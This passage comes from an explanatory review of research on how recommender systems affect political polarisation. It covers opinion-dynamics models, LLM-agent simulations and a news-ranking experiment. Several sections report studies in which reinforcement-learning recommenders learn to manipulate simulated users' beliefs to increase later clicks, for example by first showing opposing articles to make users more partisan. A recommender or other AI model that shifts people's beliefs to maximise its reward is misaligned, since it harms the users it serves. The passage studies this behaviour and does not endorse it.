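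Without bias, groups of 100 took around 5,000 rounds to reach agreement, usually on a moderate opinion. With a bias of 0.25, they took fewer than 500, and everyone ended up at the same extreme. In the terms used for individual users, extremity was at its maximum but there was no belief polarisation, since nobody disagreed. Two opposing camps could form only when β passed 0.5, and above about 0.8 they almost always did. The camps could last for thousands of rounds before everyone joined one of them.

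This seems to contradict the proof by Dandekar and colleagues that repeated averaging never increases total disagreement, no matter how similar people's contacts are to them, and even if some people never change their opinion. Dandekar and colleagues concluded that homophily, the tendency to interact with similar people, cannot polarise a society on its own, but in Mäs and Flache's simulation it can.

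Averaging and adding again give different results. Suppose two people each have a belief balance of +1, based on different arguments for the same side. If they average their opinions, both stay at +1. If they exchange arguments, both can reach +2. Like-minded people can therefore make each other more extreme without any bias, as long as each has arguments the other hasn't heard. The theorem is correct, but it rules out polarisation only for people who share their positions and not their arguments.

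To get polarisation in their own model, Dandekar and colleagues needed biased assimilation. They considered two equally large groups with opposing opinions, say 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Let h be the ratio between the chance of a tie within a group and the chance of a tie across groups, and let b be the strength of the bias in their formula. There are three possible outcomes:

- If b is at least 1, the groups move to 1 and 0.
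- If b is below 1 but at least 2/(h + 1), they settle at two fixed opinions on either side of the middle.
- If b is lower than that, they agree on 0.5.

Full polarisation thus requires a strong bias, but homophily affects the outcome when the bias is weaker. If people are three times as likely to have ties within their group (h = 3), the lower threshold is 0.5, and groups with a bias of 0.3 come to agree. If a platform raised h to 9 by mostly connecting like-minded people, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and the same groups would settle at about 0.89 and 0.11. They would move apart if they started at 0.6 and 0.4, but closer together if they started at 0.95 and 0.05.

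### Three recommenders

Dandekar and colleagues also analysed recommenders directly. In this analysis, each person owns books that are either red or blue, and the share of red books represents the person's opinion. The recommenders only follow chains of ownership, from the person to one of their books, to someone else who owns it, and then to another of that owner's books. They have no information about the colours.

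- **SimpleSALSA** follows one such chain at random and recommends the book at the end.
- **SimpleICF** picks one of the person's books at random and recommends the book that people who own it most often own too.
- **SimplePPR** follows a very large number of chains and recommends the book it reaches most often.

An unbiased person is equally likely to accept a red or a blue recommendation. A biased person whose books are 60% red accepts a red recommendation with probability 0.6 and a blue one with probability 0.4. A recommender is polarising for someone with mostly red books if the share of red books is higher among those they accept than among those they already own.

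For a person with 60% red books, in a large population where the share of red books has a variance of 0.05, the formulas give:

| Recommender | Red share of recommendations | Red share of books a biased person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 52% | 62% |
| SimpleICF | 60% | 69% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% |

An unbiased person accepts books of each colour in the proportions shown in the middle column. SimpleSALSA therefore moderates this person and SimpleICF leaves them unchanged, but both polarise a biased person. SimplePPR polarises everyone, because it recommends only red books even when red books have just a small majority.

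All three recommenders use the same data, so their results differ because of how they choose items. Drawing items in proportion to a person's tastes preserves the mix, whereas always picking the most likely item, as SimplePPR does, removes the minority taste. Engagement ranking, which shows the highest-scoring items first, is closer to SimplePPR. But real items differ in more than colour, and a feed shows many at once, so the top of the list would rarely be this uniform.

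### Recommending people with similar opinions

In a bounded-confidence model, recommending similar people can keep a population divided without making anyone more extreme. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, simulated 500 people with random opinions between 0 and 1. Two people who meet both move to the midpoint between their opinions, but only if the distance between them is below a tolerance limit. The platform makes some meetings more likely than others, by choosing each person's partner with a probability proportional to

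distance^(−γ)

With γ = 0, all partners are equally likely to be chosen. With γ = 1, a partner at a distance of 0.1 is four times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.4, and with γ = 1.6, about nine times as likely.

When the tolerance limit was 0.32, people reached a single shared opinion without this selection, but usually ended up in two clusters with γ at 1.6. At a tolerance of 0.35, new clusters began to appear when γ reached 1.3, and above 0.4 people always ended up in a single cluster. Stronger selection also increased the average distance between the final opinions.

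Even where people eventually agreed, selection delayed agreement, because each meeting between similar people settles only a small difference. With a tolerance of 0.4, raising γ from 1 to 1.5 made agreement take roughly 20 times as long. A real population might not agree before the topic changed.

Sîrbu and colleagues describe these results as increased polarisation, but they also prove that every meeting that changes opinions reduces the total distance between people. The selection leaves people further apart than they would have been without it, but closer together than when they started. If belief polarisation is defined as growth in the distance between groups, the selection slows depolarisation. A recommender could therefore have had an effect even if a survey found no growth in disagreement.

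### If disagreement repels people

In the models so far, disagreeable items have either persuaded people or had no effect. Rejection models assume that they can also repel people. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, combined attraction and repulsion in one formula. When someone sees an item, their opinion changes by

a · (1 − k · distance) · (item − opinion)

where a is the persuasiveness of the item and k measures how quickly its influence fades with distance. Once the distance exceeds 1/k, the sign changes and the person moves away.

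With a = 0.5 and k = 2, an item at 0.4 moves a reader with an opinion of 0.2 to 0.26, but an item at 0.9 moves them to 0.06. A feed that shows this reader only items near 0.2 prevents the second reaction.

In simulations with 50 people, Keijzer and colleagues varied how many others each person could hear from, starting with those whose opinions were closest. When people heard only from a few similar others, they formed groups whose opinions stayed fairly close to those of other groups, except when even slight disagreement repelled them. When they could hear from about 80% of the population, everyone came to agree if only large differences of opinion repelled people, but the population split into two camps at opposite ends of the scale if smaller differences were enough. More diverse feeds could therefore end polarisation or cause it.

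To find out which is more likely, Keijzer and colleagues ran two experiments in 2020 with people they recruited through Facebook advertisements in the Netherlands. In the first, 199 people with an interest in politics gave their opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinational companies. They then read a post of 100 to 200 words for or against each policy and gave their opinions again.

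On average, people moved towards the posts, but they moved a smaller share of the way when the post was further from their own view. They were estimated to start moving away from a post when its distance from their view exceeded about 80% of the opinion scale, so someone at 0.1 would move away only from a post above 0.9. The evidence for this reversal was weak. In a follow-up a week later, with fewer participants, the estimated turning point was 73%, and the movement towards the posts seemed, if anything, to have grown.

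The moral language of the posts also mattered. According to the estimates, very right-wing participants moved away from arguments about harm and fairness, however close the argument's position was to their own, but moved towards arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. This effect had disappeared a week later, but it suggests that a post's moral language can put people off even when they don't strongly disagree with its conclusion.

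The second experiment used posts that participants in the first had written. Among its 272 participants, opinions changed no more than in a control group that read nothing. Short posts by ordinary users, which are what people mostly see on social media, may have little influence.

Keijzer and colleagues put the estimates from the first experiment into their simulation and ran it 10,000 times. The more of the population the simulated people could hear from, the less polarised they became, because repulsion was too rare to outweigh attraction. This supports more diverse feeds, but only for topics like these two, which the researchers chose partly because they were not too divisive. It also relies on the first experiment, in which posts did change opinions. If the second experiment is more typical, changing the mix of posts would have little effect in either direction.

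### Rational users

A person can come to hold an extreme belief without misjudging any argument. Someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies the odds of a claim by the strength of each new piece of evidence, which is the same as adding on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each item points to the right answer 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each supporting item then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each opposing item divides them by 1.5. After 30 supporting and 20 opposing items, a reader who started at 50% is 98% certain. That confidence is justified if the items were a random sample, but much too high if a recommender picked them because they were agreeable and the reader didn't allow for this.

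Belkin and Madsen (2025), in *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, simulated Bayesian users under three different algorithms. Personalised recommendations caused a small but statistically significant increase in polarisation. Giving users a preference for novelty did not significantly reduce it, which Belkin and Madsen took as a warning about remedies that target personalisation bubbles. Researchers can run a simulation as often as they like, so even a tiny effect can reach statistical significance, and the published abstract does not give the size of the increase.

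A study published in April 2026, described in the University of Groningen's *How a free flow of information can amplify incorrect ideas*, reached a similar conclusion using a simulation with no recommender. The simulated people honestly exchanged as many observations as they could and processed them perfectly, but they were more likely to meet people with similar beliefs. This alone could amplify incorrect ideas in like-minded groups.

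### Language-model agents

All these models represent an item as a number. Some researchers now use large language models to simulate the users, who can then write and read posts. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, put human participants into a network of such simulated users. Polarised discussions provoked stronger emotions and made participants more aware of belonging to a group. Biased recommendations combined with polarised content to skew what participants engaged with, though a change in engagement need not mean a change in belief.

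*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, 2026) replaced all the users with agents. In the main experiments, 100 agents discussed remote work. Each agent had a level of stubbornness and one of 11 opinions, ranging from "as strongly against as you can be" to equally strong support. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and the agents who received it either chose a new opinion or kept their old one. The agents had no memory of earlier posts, so they weren't accumulating arguments.

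Without recommendations, an agent's posts reached only its neighbours in the network, five on average. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared this with two kinds of recommendation. One added 200 connections before the start, and the other showed each post to four additional agents. For each kind, they chose whom to recommend either by the number of shared neighbours or by a combination of closeness in the network and similarity of opinion. Counting shared neighbours ignores opinions, but the agents' initial opinions were similar within communities, so this method could still bring like-minded agents together.

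Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, ended at 0.64 without recommendations. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12 and raised average extremity from 0.80 to between 0.90 and 0.92. These differences were statistically significant over ten runs, and the results were broadly similar with other topics, networks and language models.

Some of this behaviour comes from the prompt, which stated that an agreeing post can strengthen an agent's view, that a strongly opposing post can provoke the agent into moving further away, and that keeping its view is normal. In tests of individual reactions, between 27% and 40% of agents, depending on the language model, moved further towards their own side after a post from the opposite side. The Dutch experiments found only weak signs of repulsion, and only when views were very far apart, so the agents may move away from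 opposing views more readily than people do. Two of the three language models also tended to drift in one direction regardless of the posts, one slightly against the topic and the other slightly in favour.

The recommendations also gave agents much more to read, because each post reached about nine agents instead of five. To separate this from the effect of which agents saw which posts, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each run with recommendations once the agents had received as many posts as in the run without them. This took 113 steps on average instead of 200. Polarisation was then between 0.68 and 0.72, compared with 0.64 without recommendations. Stopping early reduced the largest increase in polarisation from 0.12 to 0.08 and roughly halved the rise in extremity, to between 0.05 and 0.07.

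When someone has a fixed amount of time to read, each recommended post replaces another, so the matched comparison is closer to what ranking does. If recommendations keep people on the platform longer, the extra reading is part of the recommendations' effect, and the unmatched figures are also relevant.

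## Recommenders trained for long-term engagement

Rossi and colleagues' news aggregator only compared past clicks, so the extra clicks it gained by changing its user's opinion were accidental. Some companies instead train recommenders to maximise engagement over a session, a day or several months. Such a system can learn which items lead to more clicks later, so it may learn to change people's beliefs if doing so increases later clicks.

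### From the next click to the total

A recommender that maximises immediate clicks ranks items by the probability that the user will click now. To maximise clicks over months, a system has to compare whole sequences of items, and there are far too many to try. With only 1,000 items, there are a billion possible sequences of three.

Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error. The state is what the system has on record about the user, such as recent items and clicks. An action is a recommendation, and the reward is a number chosen by the designer, say 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each state. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow each action. After every recommendation, it adjusts the estimate:

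new Q = old Q + α · (reward + γ · best Q in the next state − old Q)

α sets the speed of learning, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0, only the next click matters, while with γ = 0.99, a click 100 recommendations later counts for 37% of a click now. The system also has to pick some items at random, because otherwise it would have no data on what they lead to.

This formula has no term for beliefs. If people click more in the weeks after seeing videos of a certain kind, the Q for that kind rises, whether the videos introduced them to a hobby or made them angrier about politics.

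### Russell's predictability argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to present items the user likes. He wrote that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, so a recommendation algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

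The argument needs three premises:

1. **Extreme users are more predictable**, so the system can find items that they click on more reliably.
2. **Items can move users** towards the extremes.
3. **The system can learn this** from its data, and the later clicks make up for any that it loses along the way.

Predictability is useful to the system only if it leads to clicks, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but generates no engagement. Suppose a moderate clicks on half of all items from either side, while a partisan clicks on 80% from one side and 10% from the other. The partisan clicks less on a random feed drawn equally from both sides (45% against 50%), but much more on a feed that shows only the preferred side (80% against 50%).

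In an invented example with two periods, a system can first show the user either a balanced analysis or a polemic. The analysis leaves the user unchanged, but the polemic makes the user more partisan and so more likely to click on the next item.

| Opening item | Chance of a click now | Chance of a click next time | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Polemic | 45% | 60% | 1.05 |

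A system that maximises immediate clicks shows the analysis first. One that counts both periods equally shows the polemic first, as does any system with γ above 0.5. If the polemic changes only two users in five, the average chance of a click next time is 54%. The polemic's expected total then falls to 0.99 clicks, so the system that counts both periods equally shows the analysis first. But if the change lasts for a third period, the polemic gets more expected clicks than the analysis, 1.53 compared with 1.50.

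If the polemic had a 55% chance of a click now, even the short-sighted system would pick it, and the user would become just as partisan. A commenter on zdgroff's (2021) forum post about Russell's claim, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, suggested that extreme items might get more clicks now and make people more extreme as a side effect. A feed full of extreme items fits both this explanation and Russell's. To tell them apart, the commenter proposed giving a system the choice in the table, between an item that gets more clicks now and one that gets fewer but polarises those who click.

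### What simulated systems learned

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave a Q-learning system a choice of this kind. The system recommended 30 articles to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 per click. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Kasirzadeh and Evans also programmed left-wing and right-wing users to become more likely to click on articles from their own side each time they saw one from the opposing side.

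The system learned to exploit this rule. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it found out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposite side, which got few clicks. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which by then got many more clicks. The rule did not apply to centrists, who mostly got centrist articles.

Showing opposing articles first can increase total clicks. If each right-wing article multiplies a strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.2, four of them raise that chance from 40% to the simulation's maximum of 75%. Showing 26 left-wing articles after that gives an expected total of 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9 clicks, compared with 12 from showing 30 left-wing articles.

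The articles that made these users more extreme were ones they disagreed with. A recommender trained for long-term engagement could therefore polarise people while favouring items they disagree with, and a researcher who checked only for too many agreeable items would miss the polarisation.

A much simpler policy earned a similar reward. It picked the first ten articles at random and then recommended only the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this to suggest that systems may learn to manipulate users even when safer policies do nearly as well. But about three of the ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so the simple policy also polarised users, though it was not designed to.

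#### A system with a reward for extreme clicks

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis (Sparr, 2022), uses a more detailed model of political belief. Beliefs run from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. Most users start in one of two overlapping groups, centred on −0.5 and 0.3, and nobody starts beyond ±0.8. Items fall into seven categories, from far left to far right. The recommender has access to the categories of its last 100 recommendations and whether the user clicked on each one, but not to the user's beliefs.

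Sparr wrote the users' reactions into the simulation:

- **Clicking.** The closer an item is to the user's belief, the more likely the user is to click.
- **Belief change.** If d is the item's position minus the user's belief, the belief shifts in proportion to d(1 − d²). Items less than 1 away attract the user, and items further away repel them. An item at 0.5 pulls a user at 0.2 to the right, and so does an item at −0.9, by repulsion.
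- **Trust.** Items have more influence on users who have clicked more often.
- **Leaving.** Users who rarely click become dissatisfied and may leave the platform.

Sparr compared five recommenders on the same 1,000 test users, for up to 500 recommendations each. Three of them learned by reinforcement, and they differed in which clicks earned a reward:

| Recommender | Clicks that earned a reward | Click rate | Users who left |
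|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None (no training) | 17% | 100% |
| Try several categories, then repeat the most clicked | None (no training) | 61% | 20% |
| Click-only | All | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising | Far left and far right only | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarising | Lean left, centre and lean right only | 51% | 23% |

The polarising system trained for a million episodes, each with one simulated user. By the end of the test, the remaining users had gathered near −0.8 and +0.8. For mildly partisan users, the system first recommended mild items, which built trust, and then extreme ones.

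The system had less success with centrists, about half of whom left. Sparr says this is because they had the furthest to go. The belief formula suggests another reason. No item is more than 1 away from a user at exactly 0, so the system can't use repulsion on them. It has to draw them outward with items they are unlikely to click on, which makes them dissatisfied.

After 150,000 training iterations, the system rewarded for every click had moved users towards peaks at about −0.5 and 0.25, rather than to the extremes. No far-right users remained, and there were fewer on the far left. Sparr notes that the average distance between users may still have grown, in which case belief polarisation rose even though the most extreme views became rarer.

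Extreme users offered this system little advantage, because Sparr's click formula depends on the distance between item and belief, not on how extreme the belief is. A centrist shown centrist items clicks as readily as a partisan shown partisan ones. The simulation therefore leaves out Russell's premise that extreme users are more predictable. Sparr rewarded the polarising system for polarising users because the thesis is about deliberate manipulation.

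Sparr considers the lower click rate and the loss of users a strong argument against deploying such a system. But the polarising system's click rate was only one percentage point lower than the click-only system's, and its departure rate only three points higher, which would hardly deter an owner with a political motive.

### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to check a recommender before release. Russell was one of the four researchers. Their method has four steps:

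1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice.
2. Simulate these users with the new recommender, to forecast how it would change their preferences.
3. Compare the forecast with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers trust. One option is no change at all, and another is the change that would occur if the recommendations were random.
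4. Retrain the recommender with a reward that also depends on how much users would have valued the chosen items under the safe preferences.

For example, suppose an item scores 0.9 by the user's current preferences, 0.1 by their original preferences and 0.2 by the preferences a random feed would have produced. With equal weights, its total is 1.2. An item that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 has a total of 1.7, so it ranks higher, although the user would currently enjoy it less.

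Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices were less random in certain regions of preference space, which built Russell's premise about predictability into the simulation. The long-horizon system pushed users towards one such region, and a short-horizon system pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

| Value of the chosen items, by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
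|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system had the highest engagement, but its users chose items that had no value to them by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30%, which left the penalised system 8% below the short-sighted one. A company would therefore need a reason other than engagement to choose the penalised system over the short-sighted one.

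These figures come from a test in which the researchers knew exactly how the simulated users change. When they had to estimate this from past choices, the penalty worked almost as well. They still assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, and real people's beliefs are more complicated.

A random feed may also not be a safe standard. In Deffuant and colleagues' model, a balanced random supply of new arguments was enough to make readers extreme, so a system that had the same effect would not be penalised for it. The method can also penalise changes that people would welcome, such as a new interest.

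In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) studied users who move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Such users will come to love almost any repeatedly recommended item that they don't start out disliking. With one of the paper's settings, repeating a single item raises the user's affinity for it from 0.2 to 0.90 after nine recommendations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A system that keeps recommending any mildly liked item therefore soon gets nearly the maximum reward, so planning ahead has little advantage. Dean and Morgenstern instead looked for ways to keep preferences roughly as they were, by mixing items whose effects cancel out. For this to work, the catalogue must be varied enough, and the user's initial preferences must be known or inferred.

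### Evidence from deployed systems

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulation of this kind occurs in practice. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) described the evidence for the first three as mixed, partly because researchers define them differently. Stray worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded.

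zdgroff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would manipulate people, but doubts that current ones do. Any gain from making someone more predictable would be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing items the person already likes. The noise is a serious obstacle, though not an insuperable one. To detect a rise in the click rate from 50% to 50.1% reliably, an experimenter needs about four million users in each group, with one observation per user. Large platforms have that many. It is harder to work out which of the hundreds of items a person saw caused a change weeks later.

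The usual explanation for the missing evidence is that outsiders can't see what companies train their systems to do. Russell has called for more visibility into these algorithms, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes the companies' public documentation as minimal. Because secrecy might explain the lack of evidence, that lack is a weaker reason to doubt the effect, but evidence would also be missing if the effect did not exist.

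Companies have published some of their objectives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system that YouTube used in production to nominate candidate videos, with watch time as its measure of success. A separate model ranked the candidates. *xMTF* (2025) reports an online test of a system that combines predictions of likes, follows and other reactions into a video's final score, with daily watch time as the long-term measure. *RecoMind* (2025) covers single sessions, and in simulations its policy led users to watch 9.1% more videos for at least ten seconds than a policy that looked one step ahead did.

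*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes Spotify's work on recommending for listening habits that develop over months, using a model that predicts how strong a user's future habit with an item will be. This is close to the structure of Russell's argument, since an item gets credit for the behaviour it leads to later. But forming a podcast habit is different from adopting a more extreme belief, and the paper also notes that the industry commonly trains on brief, immediate engagement.

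Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has published some of the most detailed recent evidence. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep people coming back, but return visits are rare, delayed and hard to trace to a particular recommendation. The paper also describes full reinforcement learning as difficult to deploy, because it needs a lot of data and must choose among a vast number of items. Pinterest does use reinforcement learning for its advertisements, but without estimates of long-run value, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes as prohibitively difficult to obtain.

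Wang and colleagues trained the ranking model to predict what users would do later, mostly on the same day, such as saving or downloading more images. In one test, a reward for later downloads and screenshots increased sessions with meaningful activity by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%. Another reward gave extra weight to items outside a user's established interests. It increased saves and clicks, and raised the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%. On Pinterest, then, broadening people's interests slightly increased engagement, whereas Russell's argument suggests that their interests would narrow. But people mostly use Pinterest for ideas and inspiration, and political news may work differently.

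None of these papers reports a measurement of political beliefs. zdgroff proposed an experiment that would at least test whether recommenders make people more predictable. One group would use a recommender and another would not, and then both would be put in the same environment to see whose behaviour is easier to predict. Platforms already run randomised tests on the necessary scale. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest of a ranking trained on return visits, with about 12 million users in each group. Showing both groups the same feed for a week afterwards would have been enough to compare their predictability, and a survey of their opinions could have shown whether any difference extended to beliefs.

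## A ranked news list shaped by its readers' clicks

Most of the recommenders discussed so far learned from the person they were serving. On many platforms, what someone sees also depends on what other people have clicked on, liked and shared. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied this with a short list of news articles that moved popular articles up. When likes and shares raised an article's rank, and readers on the left, in the centre and on the right had separate rankings, people on both sides clicked on more extreme articles from their own side. This can happen without anyone's opinion changing, because each reader's clicks alter the list for the next reader.

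### How one click changes the list

Each article and each reader has a stance of −2 (extreme left), −1 (moderate left), 0 (centre), 1 (moderate right) or 2 (extreme right). The list contains ten articles about the same event, two for each stance. Readers arrive one at a time. Each clicks on one article and may then highlight it by liking or sharing it.

Two things determine the click. One is position bias, the tendency to click on whatever is near the top. Its strength, β, is how many times more likely an article is to get a click than it would be one place lower. The other is a click table, which gives the share of clicks that readers of each stance would give to articles of each stance if position made no difference. A reader with no preference would give 20% to each. The chance of a click on an article in position r is proportional to

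β^(10 − r) × the entry in the click table

Suppose β is 1.09 and a reader's entries are 30% for extreme-left articles and 20% for centrist ones. If position made no difference, the reader would be 1.5 times as likely to choose a given extreme-left article as a given centrist one. If the centrist article is second and the extreme-left one sixth, the centrist article's higher position multiplies its relative chance of being chosen by 1.09⁴, or about 1.41, which almost cancels the reader's preference.

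After the click, the reader highlights the article with a probability that depends on the reader's stance and the article's. The platform then adds to the article's popularity and sorts the list again. A click adds 1, and a highlight adds a further η, the highlight reward, which is one of the platform's two settings. Readers are grouped into left (−2 and −1), centre (0) and right (1 and 2), and each group has its own ranking. The platform's other setting, the personalisation parameter λ, runs from 0 to 1 and reduces the effect of readers on other groups' rankings. The article gains the full amount in the reader's own group, and that amount multiplied by 1 − λ in the other two.

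| Setting | Plain click: own group / other groups | Highlighted click: own group / other groups |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, η = 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| λ = 0, η = 100 | 1 / 1 | 101 / 101 |
| λ = 1, η = 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| λ = 1, η = 100 | 1 / 0 | 101 / 0 |

Suppose λ = 1 and η = 100, and a moderate article has a popularity of 40 in the left group's ranking while an extreme one has 25. An extreme-left reader clicks on the extreme article and shares it, which raises its popularity to 126 in the left group and leaves it unchanged in the others. The next left-leaning reader, who may be a moderate, sees the extreme article above the moderate one. The moderate article would need 87 plain clicks to overtake the extreme one, so with η at 100 the platform ranks articles almost entirely by their highlights.

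### Who clicks and who highlights

D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 432 US residents, balanced by gender and party, in May and June 2025 to estimate how people choose and react to news. For each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), participants gave their stance, saw ten headlines labelled left, centre or right, and clicked on one. They then saw the article and said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do nothing if they came across it on social media. The headlines appeared in random order, and clicks did not change that order.

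Position bias was mild, with β at about 1.09, but over nine places it made an article at the top about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the same article at the bottom. Readers also preferred articles that shared their stance. Compared with chance, centrists chose centrist articles about twice as often, and extreme readers chose articles of their own stance about 1.5 times as often.

Extreme readers also highlighted a larger share of the articles they clicked on. The figure was about 50% on the extreme left and about 47% on the extreme right, compared with 30–40% among moderates and centrists. Highlighting showed only an intention to share, and nobody actually shared anything. "Extreme" here describes a reader's position on a topic, not their politics in general. Many participants who called themselves moderate overall took an extreme position on at least one of the four topics, so strong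 feelings about a single issue may explain some of the extra highlighting.

The difference in activity matters only if the platform rewards highlights. With η = 0, a click from an extreme reader counts as much as any other. With η = 100, extreme readers, who highlight half the time, add 5,100 points per 100 clicks, while readers who highlight 35% of the time add 3,600. Extreme readers have about 1.4 times as much influence per click. Raising η further hardly changes this, because the ratio can't exceed 50/35, or about 1.43.

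This extra influence reaches moderates because they share a ranking with the extreme readers on their side. Full personalisation removes the clicks of centrists and opponents, which would have pushed other articles up, but keeps those of the most active partisans. If each of the five stances had its own ranking, extreme readers could not push articles up the moderates' list. The effect on moderates therefore depends partly on how broadly a platform groups its users.

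### Simulating the four settings

D'Ignazi and colleagues put these estimates into a simulation and ran it 1,000 times for each setting, with 250 artificial readers per run. They measured two things about the clicks:

- **Audience extremism** is the average distance of the clicked articles from the centre, from 0 to 2.
- **Audience polarisation** is the average stance of the articles that right-leaning readers clicked on, minus the average for left-leaning readers.

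For example, if right-leaning readers' clicks average 0.7 and left-leaning readers' clicks average −0.6, audience polarisation is 1.3. Both measures describe what people read, unlike extremity and belief polarisation, which describe what they think. Every reader's stance is fixed in the simulation, so any increase comes entirely from the order of the list.

Polarisation and extremism both rose as either personalisation or the highlight reward increased, and were highest for every topic when both parameters were at their maximum. Personalisation alone produced more polarisation than the highlight reward alone for all four topics. It also produced more extremism for immigration and climate change, and about as much for gender and vaccination.

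One reason is that left-leaning and right-leaning readers push up different articles in a shared list, so they partly cancel each other out when everyone's clicks count equally. Personalisation removes this cancelling effect completely, while the highlight reward only makes some readers' clicks count somewhat more than others'.

### Readers and rankings together

D'Ignazi and colleagues then let real people change the rankings. They recruited 1,534 participants and compared a neutral list (both parameters at zero) with a personalised list (λ = 1 and η = 100). For each setting and topic they ran three separate lists, 24 in all, and each list received about 253 clicks. Every participant did one task per topic, and none knew how the headlines were ranked.

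The average positions of the articles, where 1 is the top and 10 the bottom, show what the readers did to the lists:

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, all readers | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centre | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

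In the neutral list, centrist articles rose to the top. Right-wing articles sank, probably because the readers leaned slightly left. Personalisation therefore changed the list more for right-leaning readers, for whom extreme-right articles climbed from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. With β at 1.09, climbing 4.5 places makes an article nearly 1.5 times as likely to be clicked as one that stays in place.

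Left-leaning and right-leaning readers both clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist articles. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. Audience extremism rose for all four topics, though the rise for climate change was not significant. Audience polarisation rose for every topic except gender. Across the eight combinations of topic and setting, the simulation's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the measured values for both extremism and polarisation.

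The statistical tests are less reliable than they seem from the number of participants. Clicks on the same list are not independent, because each click changes what later readers see, and there were only three lists per topic and setting. Even if all three personalised lists had scored higher than all three neutral ones, a one-sided test on the lists would give a p-value of exactly 0.05, just short of the usual threshold. D'Ignazi and colleagues partly addressed the lack of independence by also testing blocks of 10 to 50 consecutive clicks, which gave the same pattern of significance as individual clicks.

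The experiment also changed both parameters at once, so the evidence that personalisation matters more comes only from the simulation. Testing this on people would require two more settings, one with personalisation alone and one with the highlight reward alone.

All ten articles were always on the list, so a left-leaning reader had four left-wing articles out of ten in both settings. The list therefore had no agreeable-item bias, and the ranking affected what people read only by changing the order.

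Participants also had to click on something, and every headline was about the same political event. On a real platform, they could have skipped the headlines or moved on to another topic. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that the effect could be stronger on real platforms, where very active users can comment many times on one post, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

The study recorded participants' stance on each topic before they saw the headlines, and then which headlines they clicked on. Unlike some other laboratory studies, it did not measure their stance again afterwards. It is therefore good evidence that a ranking can lead people to click on more extreme items they agree with, but it doesn't show whether their beliefs then became more extreme.

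### When rewarding highlights makes things worse

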